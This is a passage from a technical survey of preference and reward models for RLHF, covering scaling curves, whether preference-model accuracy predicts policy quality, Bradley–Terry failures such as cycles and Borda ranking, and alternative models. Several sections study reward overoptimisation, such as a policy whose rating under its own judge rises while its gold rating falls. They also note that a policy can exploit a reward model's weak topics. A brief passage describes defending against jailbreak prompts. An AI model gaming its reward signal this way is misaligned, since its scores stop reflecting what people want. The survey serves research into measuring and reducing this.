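
The remaining doubts come from using a model as the annotator. A gold model gives each response one consistent score, so the comparisons satisfy the Bradley–Terry assumption by design, even when the researchers add noise. People differ in taste and may share biases that no simulation includes. The gold model also makes mistakes. When the proxy in the riddle example chose from 30,000 responses, it selected an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, above "A sponge" at 0.48.

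Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted responses from a fixed policy, and they leave tests with human preferences and policy training to future work. They also found the best n by looking at the gold reward, which a developer cannot do.

### Why the loss can follow a power law when the gain does not

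The held-out loss can follow a power law while the gold reward follows a √log M law, because the loss is an average over ordinary pairs. The gain in gold reward depends on finding exceptional responses, which become rare quickly as the reward rises. For normally distributed rewards, the best of 100 responses is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 is only 3.9.

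Suppose a proxy is reliable for up to some number of responses, and this limit grows as a power of M. The gain then grows in proportion to √log M. The table extends the earlier hypothetical example, in which the excess loss halves with each 16-fold increase in data. It assumes that the limit grows with √M and that the proxy picks the best of n responses for any n up to that limit.

| Comparisons | Excess loss | Usable n | Gain in standard deviations |
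|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.100 | 100 | 2.51 |
| 160,000 | 0.050 | 400 | 2.97 |
| 2.56 million | 0.025 | 1,600 | 3.37 |
| 41 million | 0.0125 | 6,400 | 3.74 |

The excess loss falls by the same factor from each row to the next, as a power law requires, while the gain rises by 0.46, then 0.40, then 0.37.

Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula is also compatible with the law. If α stays constant and β falls as 1/√log M, then the height of the peak, α²/(4β), grows like √log M, and the KL divergence at the peak grows like log M. Their measurements of α and β were too irregular to confirm this.

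The √log M law applies when the developer increases n as the proxy improves. If n stays at 100, the average gain from any proxy is at most 2.51 standard deviations, and training on more comparisons can only bring the gain closer to that limit.

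## Whether a better preference model trains a better policy

Developers who need a preference model usually see only its accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons. Scaling curves for human labels and forum votes also plot accuracy, or the closely related loss. These curves are useful in practice only if a more accurate preference model leads to a better policy. Several groups have tested this by using many different preference models to improve policies.

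### Nine preference models and their policies

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, ran an early test with human judges. They used each of nine published preference models to train a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The original Llama model first wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, every preference model's highest-scoring response became the chosen one in a pair, and a program drew the rejected one at random from that model's ranking. The researchers then used DPO to train each copy on its preference model's pairs. Over six days in September 2024, Chatbot Arena users cast 12,190 votes on responses without knowing which model had written them.

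| Preference model | Parameters | Arena score of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Athene | 70 billion | 1216 |
| Athene | 8 billion | 1209 |
| InternLM2 | 7 billion | 1204 |
| OffsetBias | 8 billion | 1200 |
| ArmoRM | 8 billion | 1189 |
| None (the starting model) | – | 1178 |
| Skywork (Llama) | 8 billion | 1176 |
| Skywork (Gemma) | 27 billion | 1173 |
| InternLM2 | 20 billion | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4 | 340 billion | 1172 |

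Each policy's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, and the best policy would beat the worst in about 56% of comparisons. The largest preference model produced the lowest-scoring policy. InternLM2's smaller preference model produced a policy that scored 31 points higher than the one from its larger model, so parameter count was a poor predictor of policy score even within one series.

Accuracy on 16,038 earlier choices by Chatbot Arena users was the best predictor of these scores, with a correlation of 0.77. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with them. With only nine models, however, the 95% interval for the 0.77 correlation runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also found this predictor by searching many measures and topics, which tends to exaggerate how well the best one predicts. The test comparisons, most of the training prompts and the final votes all came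 from the same website, so accuracy should predict less well elsewhere.

Judging each preference model by its weakest topics instead of its average raised the correlation to 0.80. The suggested explanation is that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area during training.

### How much accuracy should matter

Under simple assumptions, accuracy determines the benefit of best-of-n sampling exactly. Suppose that a proxy's score is the gold reward plus independent noise, and that both are normally distributed. Let ρ be the correlation between the proxy's scores and the gold rewards. The proxy then ranks two random responses correctly with probability

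accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

Choosing the response with the highest proxy score achieves a fraction ρ of the gain from choosing by the gold reward itself. Substituting for ρ gives

share of the possible gain = sin(π × (accuracy − 1/2))

| Accuracy against the true scores | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| 60% | 31% |
| 65% | 45% |
| 70% | 59% |
| 75% | 71% |
| 80% | 81% |
| 90% | 95% |

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) start from the same assumptions and then test how well accuracy predicts results in practice. They trained ten preference models on the same comparisons, flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each model served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they compared the gain in gold reward from optimising against the proxy with the gain from optimising against the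 gold model itself.

Accuracy on RewardBench had a correlation of 0.75 with this result for best-of-n sampling and 0.64 for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Accuracy therefore accounted for 57% of the variation for best-of-n and 41% for PPO, and proxies of similar accuracy could lead to policies of quite different quality. With one gold model, the gold reward hardly fell under stronger best-of-n selection, but with another it fell for nearly every proxy, which suggests systematic errors as well as independent noise.

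Wen and colleagues found almost no relationship between calibration error and policy quality, so reducing held-out loss only by improving calibration may not improve the policy. They ran PPO without a KL penalty, though, and calibration could matter more with one.

### The choice of test comparisons

Part of the weak relationship comes from how researchers build tests. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, studied this with 14 published preference models on mathematical problems, using correct answers in place of the gold reward. They used each model to select the best of up to 1,024 solutions to each problem, and plotted the proxy reward and the true accuracy as selection became stronger. They measured overoptimisation as the area between the two curves divided by the area under the true accuracy curve. This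 measure accounted for more than 70% of the variation in the quality of policies trained with PPO.

Measuring overoptimisation this way takes over 500,000 scored solutions per preference model, so the paper looks for a smaller test that would predict it. The last two columns show the share of the variation in overoptimisation that each test explained for two policies.

| Correct solutions in the test | Wrong solutions in the test | MetaMATH-Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
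|---|---|---|---|
| One, written by a person | One, from GPT-4 before alignment training | 3% | 1% |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a randomly chosen model | 82% | 60% |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine, from randomly chosen models | 94% | 80% |
| Three, from randomly chosen models | Three, from randomly chosen models | 94% | 84% |

RewardBench's mathematics section uses the design in the top row, pairing correct human solutions with wrong ones from GPT-4. The human solutions average 219 tokens because they skip steps, while GPT-4's tend to be wordy, so a preference model can score well by favouring short solutions. This doesn't help it compare a policy's solutions when the policy writes them all in a similar style.

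In the tests with nine wrong solutions, the preference model must rank the correct solution above all nine. A model that ranks each wrong solution above the correct one 5% of the time, independently, passes 95% of single comparisons but only 63% of these harder tests. A model with a 10% error rate passes 90% and 39%. The harder tests separate the two models more clearly, and they resemble best-of-n sampling, where a single overrated response can be selected over better ones.

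One test explained about 90% of the variation in overoptimisation but 74% of the variation in PPO results, while another explained more than 83% of the variation in PPO results. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend using their measure of overoptimisation to help design tests, rather than aiming to predict it perfectly.

The best test of a preference model also depends on how far the developer will optimise the policy against it. Wen and colleagues found that tests comparing middling with poor responses best predicted the results of best-of-n sampling. For PPO, tests comparing very good with middling responses worked better, probably because PPO moves the policy further towards responses that the gold model scores highly.

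### Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning

The largest comparison shows a sharper contrast. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder benchmark of 1,865 prompts. For most prompts, a preference model has to pick the one good response out of four. They then used 113 preference models to choose the best of 16 responses on seven standard tests of language models. The preference models' average results on these tests had a correlation of 0.87 with their benchmark scores.

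They also used PPO to train policies with 17 preference models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and a policy trained with DPO on the same preference data averaged 60.3. Preference models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 led to policies about as good as the DPO one. The benchmark gave a rough indication of policy quality only below that range.

One possible reason for the plateau is that Malik and colleagues report each policy's best checkpoint. A more accurate preference model might have allowed longer training before the policy got worse, and reporting the best checkpoint would partly hide that advantage. The policy may also have had little room to improve on these tests.

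Some of the highest-scoring preference models hardly improved the policy. They had started from a different version of the Llama language model than the policy had, although both versions came from the same base model. Results also dropped when the preference model's training prompts differed from those used for PPO. The paper therefore advises developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring preference model to their own language model, instead of using the published model directly.

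### Why an accurate model can be a poor teacher

Reinforcement learning uses the gaps between scores, which accuracy ignores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, work out the consequences. In the simplest case, the policy has one adjustable number for each possible response. Raising the number for response y increases the policy's average score at the rate

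probability of y × (score of y − average score)

Suppose a softmax policy is equally likely to write two responses. If a preference model scores them 2 and 1, policy gradient training initially changes their logits at rates of 0.25 and −0.25. If another preference model scores them 1.51 and 1.49, the rates are 0.005 and −0.005. Both models rank the pair correctly, but training starts 50 times more slowly with the second. Multiplying all of the second model's scores by 50 would fix this if nothing else depended on them. However, developers usually normalise the overall scale of the scores. If a preference model uses most of its range to separate fluent text from gibberish, the gaps between fluent responses stay small after normalisation, and the policy rarely writes gibberish.

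Reward variance measures how widely scores vary across the policy's own responses. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as variance^(−1/3), so a thousandfold drop in variance makes this minimum time ten times as long. This bound applies to both the proxy reward and the gold reward, however accurate the proxy is. They also prove that the same proxy can have high variance for one policy and low variance for another, so no single ranking of preference models suits every policy.

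A test of the theory used a published preference model as the gold model and trained five proxies on its labels. The proxies differed in how many of their training pairs came from the policy itself, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. A sixth proxy compressed the gaps between the gold scores but kept their order, so it was perfectly accurate. All the scores had the same overall scale.

| Preference model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
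|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Half from the policy | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| None from the policy | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Gold model | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold model with squeezed gaps | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass of reinforcement learning, the gain in gold reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. Early on, training on a proxy could raise the gold reward faster than training on the gold model itself. With longer training, the gains from proxies levelled off sooner than those from the gold model and could reverse, so variance affects the speed of learning more than its final result.

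The negative correlation with accuracy depends heavily on the perfectly accurate model that the researchers designed to fail. Among the five ordinary proxies, accuracy on the policy's responses rose with variance. The more practical concern is that fixed benchmarks measure accuracy on other models' responses. Of the five proxies, the one trained on none of the policy's responses was the most accurate on other models' responses and the least accurate on the policy's own.

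High reward variance doesn't guarantee a better policy either. When Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four published preference models, the model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance for every policy. Policies trained with it improved the most on its own reward but not on the gold reward. For best-of-n sampling, by contrast, a perfectly accurate preference model is always optimal, which helps explain why accuracy predicts best-of-n results better than PPO results.

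### Returns to scale in the whole pipeline

*Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) varied model sizes, data and training algorithms together. It reports that reinforcement learning from human feedback scales less well than ordinary pretraining or fine-tuning on examples. Larger policies benefited less, as in Gao and colleagues' simulations, and the gains from more data and computation soon became small.

Adding new prompts to the policy's training data can make the policy worse. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), performance fell when the share of newly collected prompts rose from 10% to 20% or 50%. The paper suggests that good prompts are scarce. In the WorldPM study, training the preference model on more comparisons did improve the policy, though this was a single run.

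### Judges and policies of different sizes

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, provide the most detailed evidence on how the size of a preference model affects the policy. They studied creative writing, where no program can check the answer. Their judges were generative reward models, which choose story A or B without giving Bradley–Terry scores. The experiment had four stages:

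1. They trained a 32-billion-parameter judge on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, with votes as labels. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs and served as the gold judge.
2. The gold judge labelled another set of about 21,800 story pairs, on which they trained judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Answer-only judges learned to reproduce the gold verdict. Reasoning judges wrote out their reasoning first and learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for a correct verdict.
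3. Policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters wrote two new stories for each prompt. A judge compared them in both orders, and DPO trained the policy on the result unless the two verdicts cancelled out.
4. The gold judge compared stories from different points in training, and a Bradley–Terry fit turned its verdicts into Elo ratings. On this scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1.

The reasoning judges were more accurate than the answer-only judges at every size on a fixed set of 1,000 story pairs. But in seven of eight matched settings, the answer-only judge led to the policy with the higher peak rating.

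| Policy parameters | Judge parameters | Peak rating with the answer-only judge, minus that with the reasoning judge | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4 billion | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4 billion | 0.6 billion | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4 billion | 1.7 billion | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4 billion | 4 billion | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | 41 | −67 to 143 |
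| 4 billion | 14 billion | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8 billion | 4 billion | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead is 126 points, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. Only five of the intervals exclude zero. The intervals reflect uncertainty in the ratings of these particular runs, not how much the results would change if someone repeated the training.

Policies trained with reasoning judges also fell an average of 130 points from their peak by the end of training, compared with 60 for those trained with answer-only judges. In one run with a 4-billion-parameter judge and policy, the policy's rating under its own reasoning judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972 late in training while its gold rating fell from 803 to 502.

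The mismatch also appeared between checkpoints of a single judge. A reasoning judge's accuracy rose from 59.7% to 79.2% after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step checkpoint trained a better policy than the 300-step one. With 1,000 test pairs, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the difference in accuracy is probably real. The difference between the policies is less certain because it comes from a single comparison.

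Large gains in judge accuracy did help the policy. Training the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge raised its accuracy from 60% to 83%, and raised the peak rating of the policy trained with it from 542 to 803. Training the answer-only judge of the same size raised its policy's peak rating from 476 to 961.

Low reward variance cannot explain why the more accurate judges did worse, since DPO uses only which story won. The kind of mistakes each judge makes may explain it better. Let Δ be the difference in log-ratios between the story that the gold judge prefers and the other story. A correct verdict gives the loss −log σ(βΔ), and a wrong one gives −log σ(−βΔ). The second loss exceeds the first by βΔ, so every wrong verdict pushes the policy towards the worse story. Random mistakes partly cancel out, but consistent ones, such as favouring one kind of opening, add up. Raychev and colleagues suggest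 this type of calculation as an explanation but did not measure the effect.

### Gains from a larger judge

A 4-billion-parameter policy reached ratings of 1,467, 1,513 and 1,630 when trained with answer-only judges of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, averaged over each run's five best checkpoints. Enlarging a judge can therefore help even when it is already bigger than the policy. The policy's rating improved less steadily with the size of reasoning judges. It reached 1,488 with the 8-billion-parameter judge but only 1,437 with the 14-billion-parameter one.

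Raychev and colleagues fitted a linear function of the logarithms of judge and policy size. For answer-only judges, doubling the judge's size added 136 points and doubling the policy's added 176. The fit explains 95% of the variation, but it uses six coefficients for 16 configurations, or three for the eight configurations of each judge type. They varied policy size only with the 4-billion-parameter judge, and judge size only with the 4-billion-parameter policy, so they have no data on what happens when both are large. They describe the fit as a summary of their runs, not a predictive law.

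The advantage of answer-only judges may also depend on the gold judge, which was itself an answer-only model from the same Qwen3 series. A different, larger Qwen3 model compared stories from two of the settings, with 40 comparisons in each, and preferred the answer-only policy's story in only 42 of 80 cases. That policy's win rate was 43% with the 4-billion-parameter judges and 63% with the 14-billion-parameter ones, whereas the gold ratings imply about 69% and 82%. Even with so few comparisons, these gaps are larger than chance would readily explain, so much of the measured advantage may reflect the gold judge's particular preferences. With the 4-billion-parameter judges, 94% of the answer-only policy's stories began with the same line.

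The experiment also can't show that reasoning itself was harmful, because the two kinds of judge differed in training method as well as answer format. The experiment included no conventional Bradley–Terry preference models, and no people judged the resulting stories.

### What an accuracy curve can predict

A scaling curve for test accuracy is most useful to a developer who plans to use best-of-n sampling and tests on responses like those the policy writes. If each doubling of the data adds one point of accuracy against the true scores, going from 70% to 75% takes 32 times as many comparisons. Under the independent-noise assumption, that increase in accuracy raises the share of the possible gain achieved from 59% to 71%.

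For reinforcement learning, the same curve can identify preference models that are too inaccurate to be useful, but it cannot reliably rank good ones. The extra five points might not improve the policy if it has reached a plateau like the one in Malik and colleagues' experiment. The policy might even be worse if the preference model improved only on other models' responses. The curve also doesn't show when to stop training, because policies trained against two equally accurate preference models can start to get worse at different points.

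A developer could measure the returns directly by training preference models on increasing numbers of comparisons, using each to train the same small policy, and asking people to judge the results. None of these studies did this with human comparisons. Frick and colleagues used human judges but ready-made preference models, while Raychev and colleagues varied model size but used a learned judge.

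## Where the Bradley–Terry assumption fails, and the alternatives

More comparisons reduce estimation error, the part of the loss that comes from having a finite sample. They do not reduce misspecification, the loss that remains when no version of the model reproduces the true preference probabilities, or label noise. A more flexible network removes some misspecification, but not the kind caused by the Bradley–Terry assumption, because no model that gives each response one score can represent certain patterns of choice.

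### A cycle of three responses

Suppose annotators choose response A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70% of the time, and C over A 70% of the time. If all three pairs are equally common, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same score, so it predicts 50% for every pair. Because the loss is convex in the scores, a fit is best when each response's predicted wins equal its actual wins. Each response wins 0.7 of its comparisons with one response and 0.3 of those with the other, a total of 1, and equal scores also predict 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

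The best fit therefore predicts 50% for every pair and has a loss of 0.693, the same as guessing. A model that predicted 70% for each pair would have a loss of

−0.7 log 0.7 − 0.3 log 0.3 = 0.611

More comparisons would not shrink the gap of 0.082. On a scaling plot, the gap would look like label noise, because the loss curve would flatten at 0.693 and a fitted formula would give that value as the floor. Repeated labels would distinguish the gap from noise, because two annotators would agree on 58% of these comparisons, which implies a floor of 0.611.

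Bradley–Terry also loses accuracy, because any ranking of the three responses gets at least one pair wrong. It matches at most 57% of the labels, while a model that could represent the cycle would match 70%.

Bradley–Terry can also fail without a cycle, because it requires the log-odds to add up. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A must beat C 84% of the time. If the true figure is only 70%, the best fit predicts 64% for A against B and for B against C, and 76% for A against C. Its loss is 0.619, only 0.008 above the minimum, and it still ranks the three correctly.

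### How often cycles occur

The available measurements of preference cycles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, come from AI judges. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) asked three language models to compare long answers to the same question. Among the triples that could reveal a cycle, GPT-4o produced one in 4.7% of cases, Llama-4 in 12.2% and Gemini-2.5 in 15.3%. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model had a cycle rate of 10.8% on two public preference datasets. Flipping a coin for each pair would give a rate of 25%.

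These rates don't show how badly Bradley–Terry fits, because noise alone can produce cycles. If three responses have scores of 2, 1 and 0 and annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, one label per pair gives a cycle 13% of the time. Under the model, however, the two directions, A–B–C–A and its reverse, are equally likely. In the 70% example, one direction would appear in 34% of triples and the other in 3%. A convincing test would collect many labels on the same triples and check whether one direction is more common.

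Sampling noise probably explains little of the result for long answers, since Jahan and colleagues ran the judges at their least random setting and took the majority of three verdicts. Sensitivity to answer order may explain more. Swapping the two answers lowered the accuracy of Gemini-2.5 and Llama-4 by about two points but hardly affected GPT-4o, which also had the fewest cycles.

No study seems to have published a cycle rate for people comparing language-model responses. Jahan and colleagues compiled 1.3 million human preferences but report the rate only for AI judges. The rate can't be calculated from most preference datasets, because each response appears in only one comparison. Datasets in which an annotator ranks several responses can't show that annotator's cycles either, because a ranking never contains a cycle.

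Tests of cyclic models have therefore used artificial cycles. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) built four test sets of 216 to 363 instances from existing ratings by changing the criterion between comparisons, so that A might beat B on honesty and B might beat C on helpfulness. No rater expressed these preferences as a set, but real cycles could plausibly arise in a similar way. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a statistical review, describes cycles arising when different aspects decide different comparisons.

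Pooling can also create cycles even when each judge's preferences are consistent. If three equal groups rank the responses A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with two thirds of the votes. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that the same thing happens inside one language model, whose choices may mix several coherent orderings. A single ranking can agree with at most two of the three steps in such a cycle, so the average majority across the steps cannot exceed 67% unless some individual judges are inconsistent.

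*Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) proposes measuring intransitivity by the distance between the observed probabilities and those of a Bradley–Terry model. This distance would be more useful here than a count of cycles because it distinguishes weak cycles from strong ones.

### What a single score does with conflicting groups

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's choice but is missing from the preference model's input, such as the annotator's identity or instructions. For example, Anthropic's public dataset combines comparisons of helpfulness with comparisons of harmlessness, and the input to a model trained on both does not indicate which quality the annotator was judging.

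They prove that a single score fitted to such pooled comparisons ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average probability of beating the others. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair is equally common. The result follows because the fit matches each response's predicted wins to its actual wins, as in the cycle above, and a higher score always means more predicted wins.

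The Borda winner need not have the highest average value to users. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises students on college admissions, most of them from high-income families. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of users have high incomes. They value a response about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, at 0 and a response about something else at 1. The remaining 20% value them at 10 and 0. The grant response is worth 2 on average and the other response 0.8. But 80% of the labels favour the other response, so the preference model scores it higher by log 4, or 1.39.

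More labels of this kind cannot correct the error. If low-income students valued the grant response at 0.5 instead of 10, its average value would fall to 0.1, but every label would stay the same. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, therefore question both the assumption that annotators have uniform preferences and the reliance on binary comparisons.

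With three responses, the one with the highest Borda count can also differ from the one most annotators prefer. If 60% of annotators rank the responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, then B has the highest Borda count even though 60% prefer A to B.

| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
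| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

A beats each of the others head to head, but B gets the highest score because everyone prefers it to C. The fitted model predicts that 58% of people will choose B over A, but 60% choose A. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of Borda-like rules. If the developer had left C out of the data, A would have scored higher than B, so their order depends on which other responses people compared.

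Annotators who understand this can exploit it. If A's supporters pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would come first. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that annotators can have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

It is unclear how closely real preference models follow the theorem. The theorem covers a fixed list of responses, each with its own score, while a real model shares what it learns across a vast range of possible responses. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* cites Dai and Fleisig for this objection and for the point that the data change as developers collect responses from new policies.

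### Ties

The Bradley–Terry model gives no probability to a tie. Rao and Kupper added one in 1967, and *TODO* (2024), a method for training policies on three-way labels, starts from their version. In their approach annotators report a tie when the difference they perceive is below some threshold η. For a score gap d, the probabilities are

P(response 1 preferred) = σ(d − η)

P(response 2 preferred) = σ(−d − η)

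and the rest is the probability of a tie. With η = 0.5, annotators would declare a tie on 24% of pairs with equal scores and 20% of pairs with a gap of 1.

Discarding ties makes the remaining preferences look stronger than they are. In this example, a true gap of 1 would appear as 1.23. But the exaggeration is between 15% and 25% for any gap up to 3, so it is close to a uniform change of scale, which a developer can offset by adjusting the KL penalty. Ties are therefore a minor problem compared with conflicting groups. Recording them requires an extra parameter and another option for annotators, but it shows when two responses are close, which is hidden when annotators must pick one.

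### When people judge decisions instead of rewards

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, kept the logistic function but questioned what the score should measure. They studied comparisons between short stretches of behaviour in a game, which the usual model scores by adding up the rewards in each stretch. Suppose a van starts five moves from its destination and loses one point per move until it arrives. Two moves towards the destination and two moves away both total −2, so the usual model predicts that people will be indifferent between them.

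Knox and colleagues instead used regret, which measures how far a stretch falls short of the best possible decisions. When moves have no random effects,

regret = value at the start − (sum of rewards + value at the end)

where the value of a position is the best total obtainable from it. The van starts at a value of −5. Moving two steps closer leaves a value of −3, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. Moving two steps away leaves a value of −7 and a regret of 4.

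Researchers taught 50 people a delivery game and collected 1,812 preferences. A preference model based on summed reward predicted these choices with a loss of 0.62, and one based on regret had a loss of 0.57, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Both models used the game's true rewards, so the difference reflects misspecification, which more data would not fix. When the researchers instead learned the rewards from the preferences, the regret model led to near-optimal policies more often with fewer than about 100 preferences. With about 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal policies.

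The two models are equivalent for a single exchange with a chatbot. Both responses start from the same prompt and end the interaction, so the start and end values cancel. The models could differ in longer conversations, where a clarifying question may give the user nothing immediately but lead to a better answer. Knox and colleagues' data don't cover that case, and using regret would require estimating how well the rest of the conversation could go.

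### Models that can represent cycles

A general preference model gives each response several numbers and computes the log-odds from both responses together. With two numbers per response, the log-odds of a beating b can be

a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

Swapping the responses reverses the sign, as it should. If A, B and C lie 120 degrees apart on a circle of radius 0.99, each beats the next 70% of the time, so this model fits the cycle exactly.

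A general preference model with two dimensions cannot represent every set of preferences. When *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) added a fourth response that beat all three members of a cycle, such a model failed to learn the cycle. The model places each response on a plane, where it beats those less than half a turn ahead of it around the centre. Three responses in a cycle surround the centre, so no fourth point can beat them all. The paper's own model, which separates transitive from cyclic preferences, found the dominant response sooner and reached a higher final accuracy. However, the cycles were constructed, and an ordinary score could already rank five of the six pairs correctly.

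When preferences are cyclic, there may be no best response. Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning, which looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Sun and colleagues cite Munos and colleagues' observation that maximising a Bradley–Terry score can differ from maximising the chance of being preferred.

How much this matters varies between the examples above:

- In the 70% cycle, the Nash policy writes A, B and C equally often. Equal Bradley–Terry scores leave the reference policy unchanged, so if that policy already wrote the three equally often, Nash learning would add nothing.
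- With the 60:40 split, the Nash policy always writes A, while the Bradley–Terry scores favour B.
- In the college example, the Nash policy never mentions the grant, because 80% of users prefer the other response. Nash learning follows majorities and ignores how strongly people care.

Nash learning also makes training more complicated, since the policy's opponent changes as the policy improves. Choosing the best of 100 responses takes 100 scores with a Bradley–Terry model, but up to 4,950 comparisons with a model that must process two responses at a time. A general preference model avoids most of this extra work by computing each response's numbers once.

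### Distributions and ordinal ratings

Siththaranjan and colleagues use a model that predicts a distribution of scores for each response instead of one number. A wide distribution indicates that hidden context may be affecting the labels. They trained such a model on Anthropic's combined helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, without labeling which comparisons came from which set, and it detected the conflict between the two objectives.

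They then used the distributions to guard against jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a chatbot answer harmful requests. A detailed answer to such a prompt may score well for helpfulness but badly for harmlessness. Penalising responses with uncertain scores greatly reduced how often the preference model favoured the jailbroken answer. A developer still has to decide how much weight to give the disagreement, and a distribution does not show which users want which answer.

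*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses ratings from 1 to 9. Its model uses the probabilities the language model assigns to the nine digits, so it needs no new output layer. Training raises the probability that a rating drawn for the chosen response exceeds one drawn for the rejected response. The final score is the average rating. The paper shows that the Bradley–Terry model is a special case in which every response has a continuous distribution of the same shape.

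Such distributions can represent weak cycles. Suppose the model gives equal probability to ratings of 2, 4 and 9 for response A; 1, 6 and 8 for B; and 3, 5 and 7 for C. A's rating then exceeds B's in five of the nine combinations, and the same holds for B against C and C against A. But all three averages are 5, so the cycle disappears when the developer averages each distribution into a single score.

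### Classifiers that only need the right order

Sun and colleagues argue that a preference model doesn't need correct probabilities if its scores put responses in the same order as the true scores, a property they call order consistency. Requiring only order consistency permits a simpler method, which ignores the pairing, labels each response as a winner or a loser, and trains an ordinary classifier to predict the label. The classifier's log-odds serve as the score.

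A classifier that scores each response separately removes the need for a network that processes two responses in parallel, so developers can use other algorithms, such as decision trees. It does not help when groups of people have conflicting preferences, because it estimates how often a response wins against the responses it was compared with, which is its Borda count.

In the experiments, a published preference model labelled between 5,000 and 40,000 comparisons, and the trained models chose the best of 500 responses. Classifiers generally gave larger gains in gold reward than Bradley–Terry models at every dataset size, and improved more consistently as comparisons were added. They were also more robust to wrong labels, although Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

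The simulated annotators chose between responses with exactly the probabilities that the Bradley–Terry model assumes, so misspecification cannot explain the classifiers' lead. The lead must come from how the two methods learn from limited, noisy data. Both methods used small models on fixed embeddings, so the result may not carry over to training a whole language model.

The same experiments tested comparisons between responses to different prompts. Such responses usually differ more in quality, so annotators make fewer mistakes when comparing them. These comparisons improved the preference models, most of all when two responses to the same prompt would have been nearly equal. But the simulation assumed that the annotator model's scores were comparable across prompts. People might find it much harder to say whether a good answer about sleep is better than a good answer about tax law.

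### Generative judges and automatic checkers

DeepSeek-GRM, a generative reward model from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, writes a critique of a response before scoring it. Reasoning in text lets the model check facts or apply different criteria to different prompts. A developer can also use more computation per judgment, for instance by sampling several critiques and averaging their scores. Scoring is much slower than with a Bradley–Terry model, which needs only one pass over each response. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* remarks that reasoning judges often struggle to beat scalar models when computation is limited.

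Developers may not need a preference model when a program can verify the answer. An automatic checker runs the code or compares the final answer with a reference, so annotators' cyclic preferences and conflicting tastes do not arise. The paper's 32-billion-parameter ordinal model identified the correct solution to mathematical problems only 73% of the time and to graduate-level science questions 58% of the time. A checker with a reliable reference would make almost no errors on either. But it cannot judge which of two correct answers is clearer, and it misses errors that its tests do not cover.

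### Comparisons at matched size and data

DeepSeek trained several kinds of preference model with 27 billion parameters, and the paper on ordinal ratings reproduces their results. The pairwise model takes both responses as input together, so, unlike the Bradley–Terry model, it can represent cyclic preferences.

| Benchmark | Bradley–Terry | Pairwise | DeepSeek-GRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 81.7 | 87.1 | 86.9 |
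| Chatbot Arena users' choices | 68.3 | 65.8 | 64.7 |
| Correct against incorrect answers | 66.7 | 64.8 | 59.8 |
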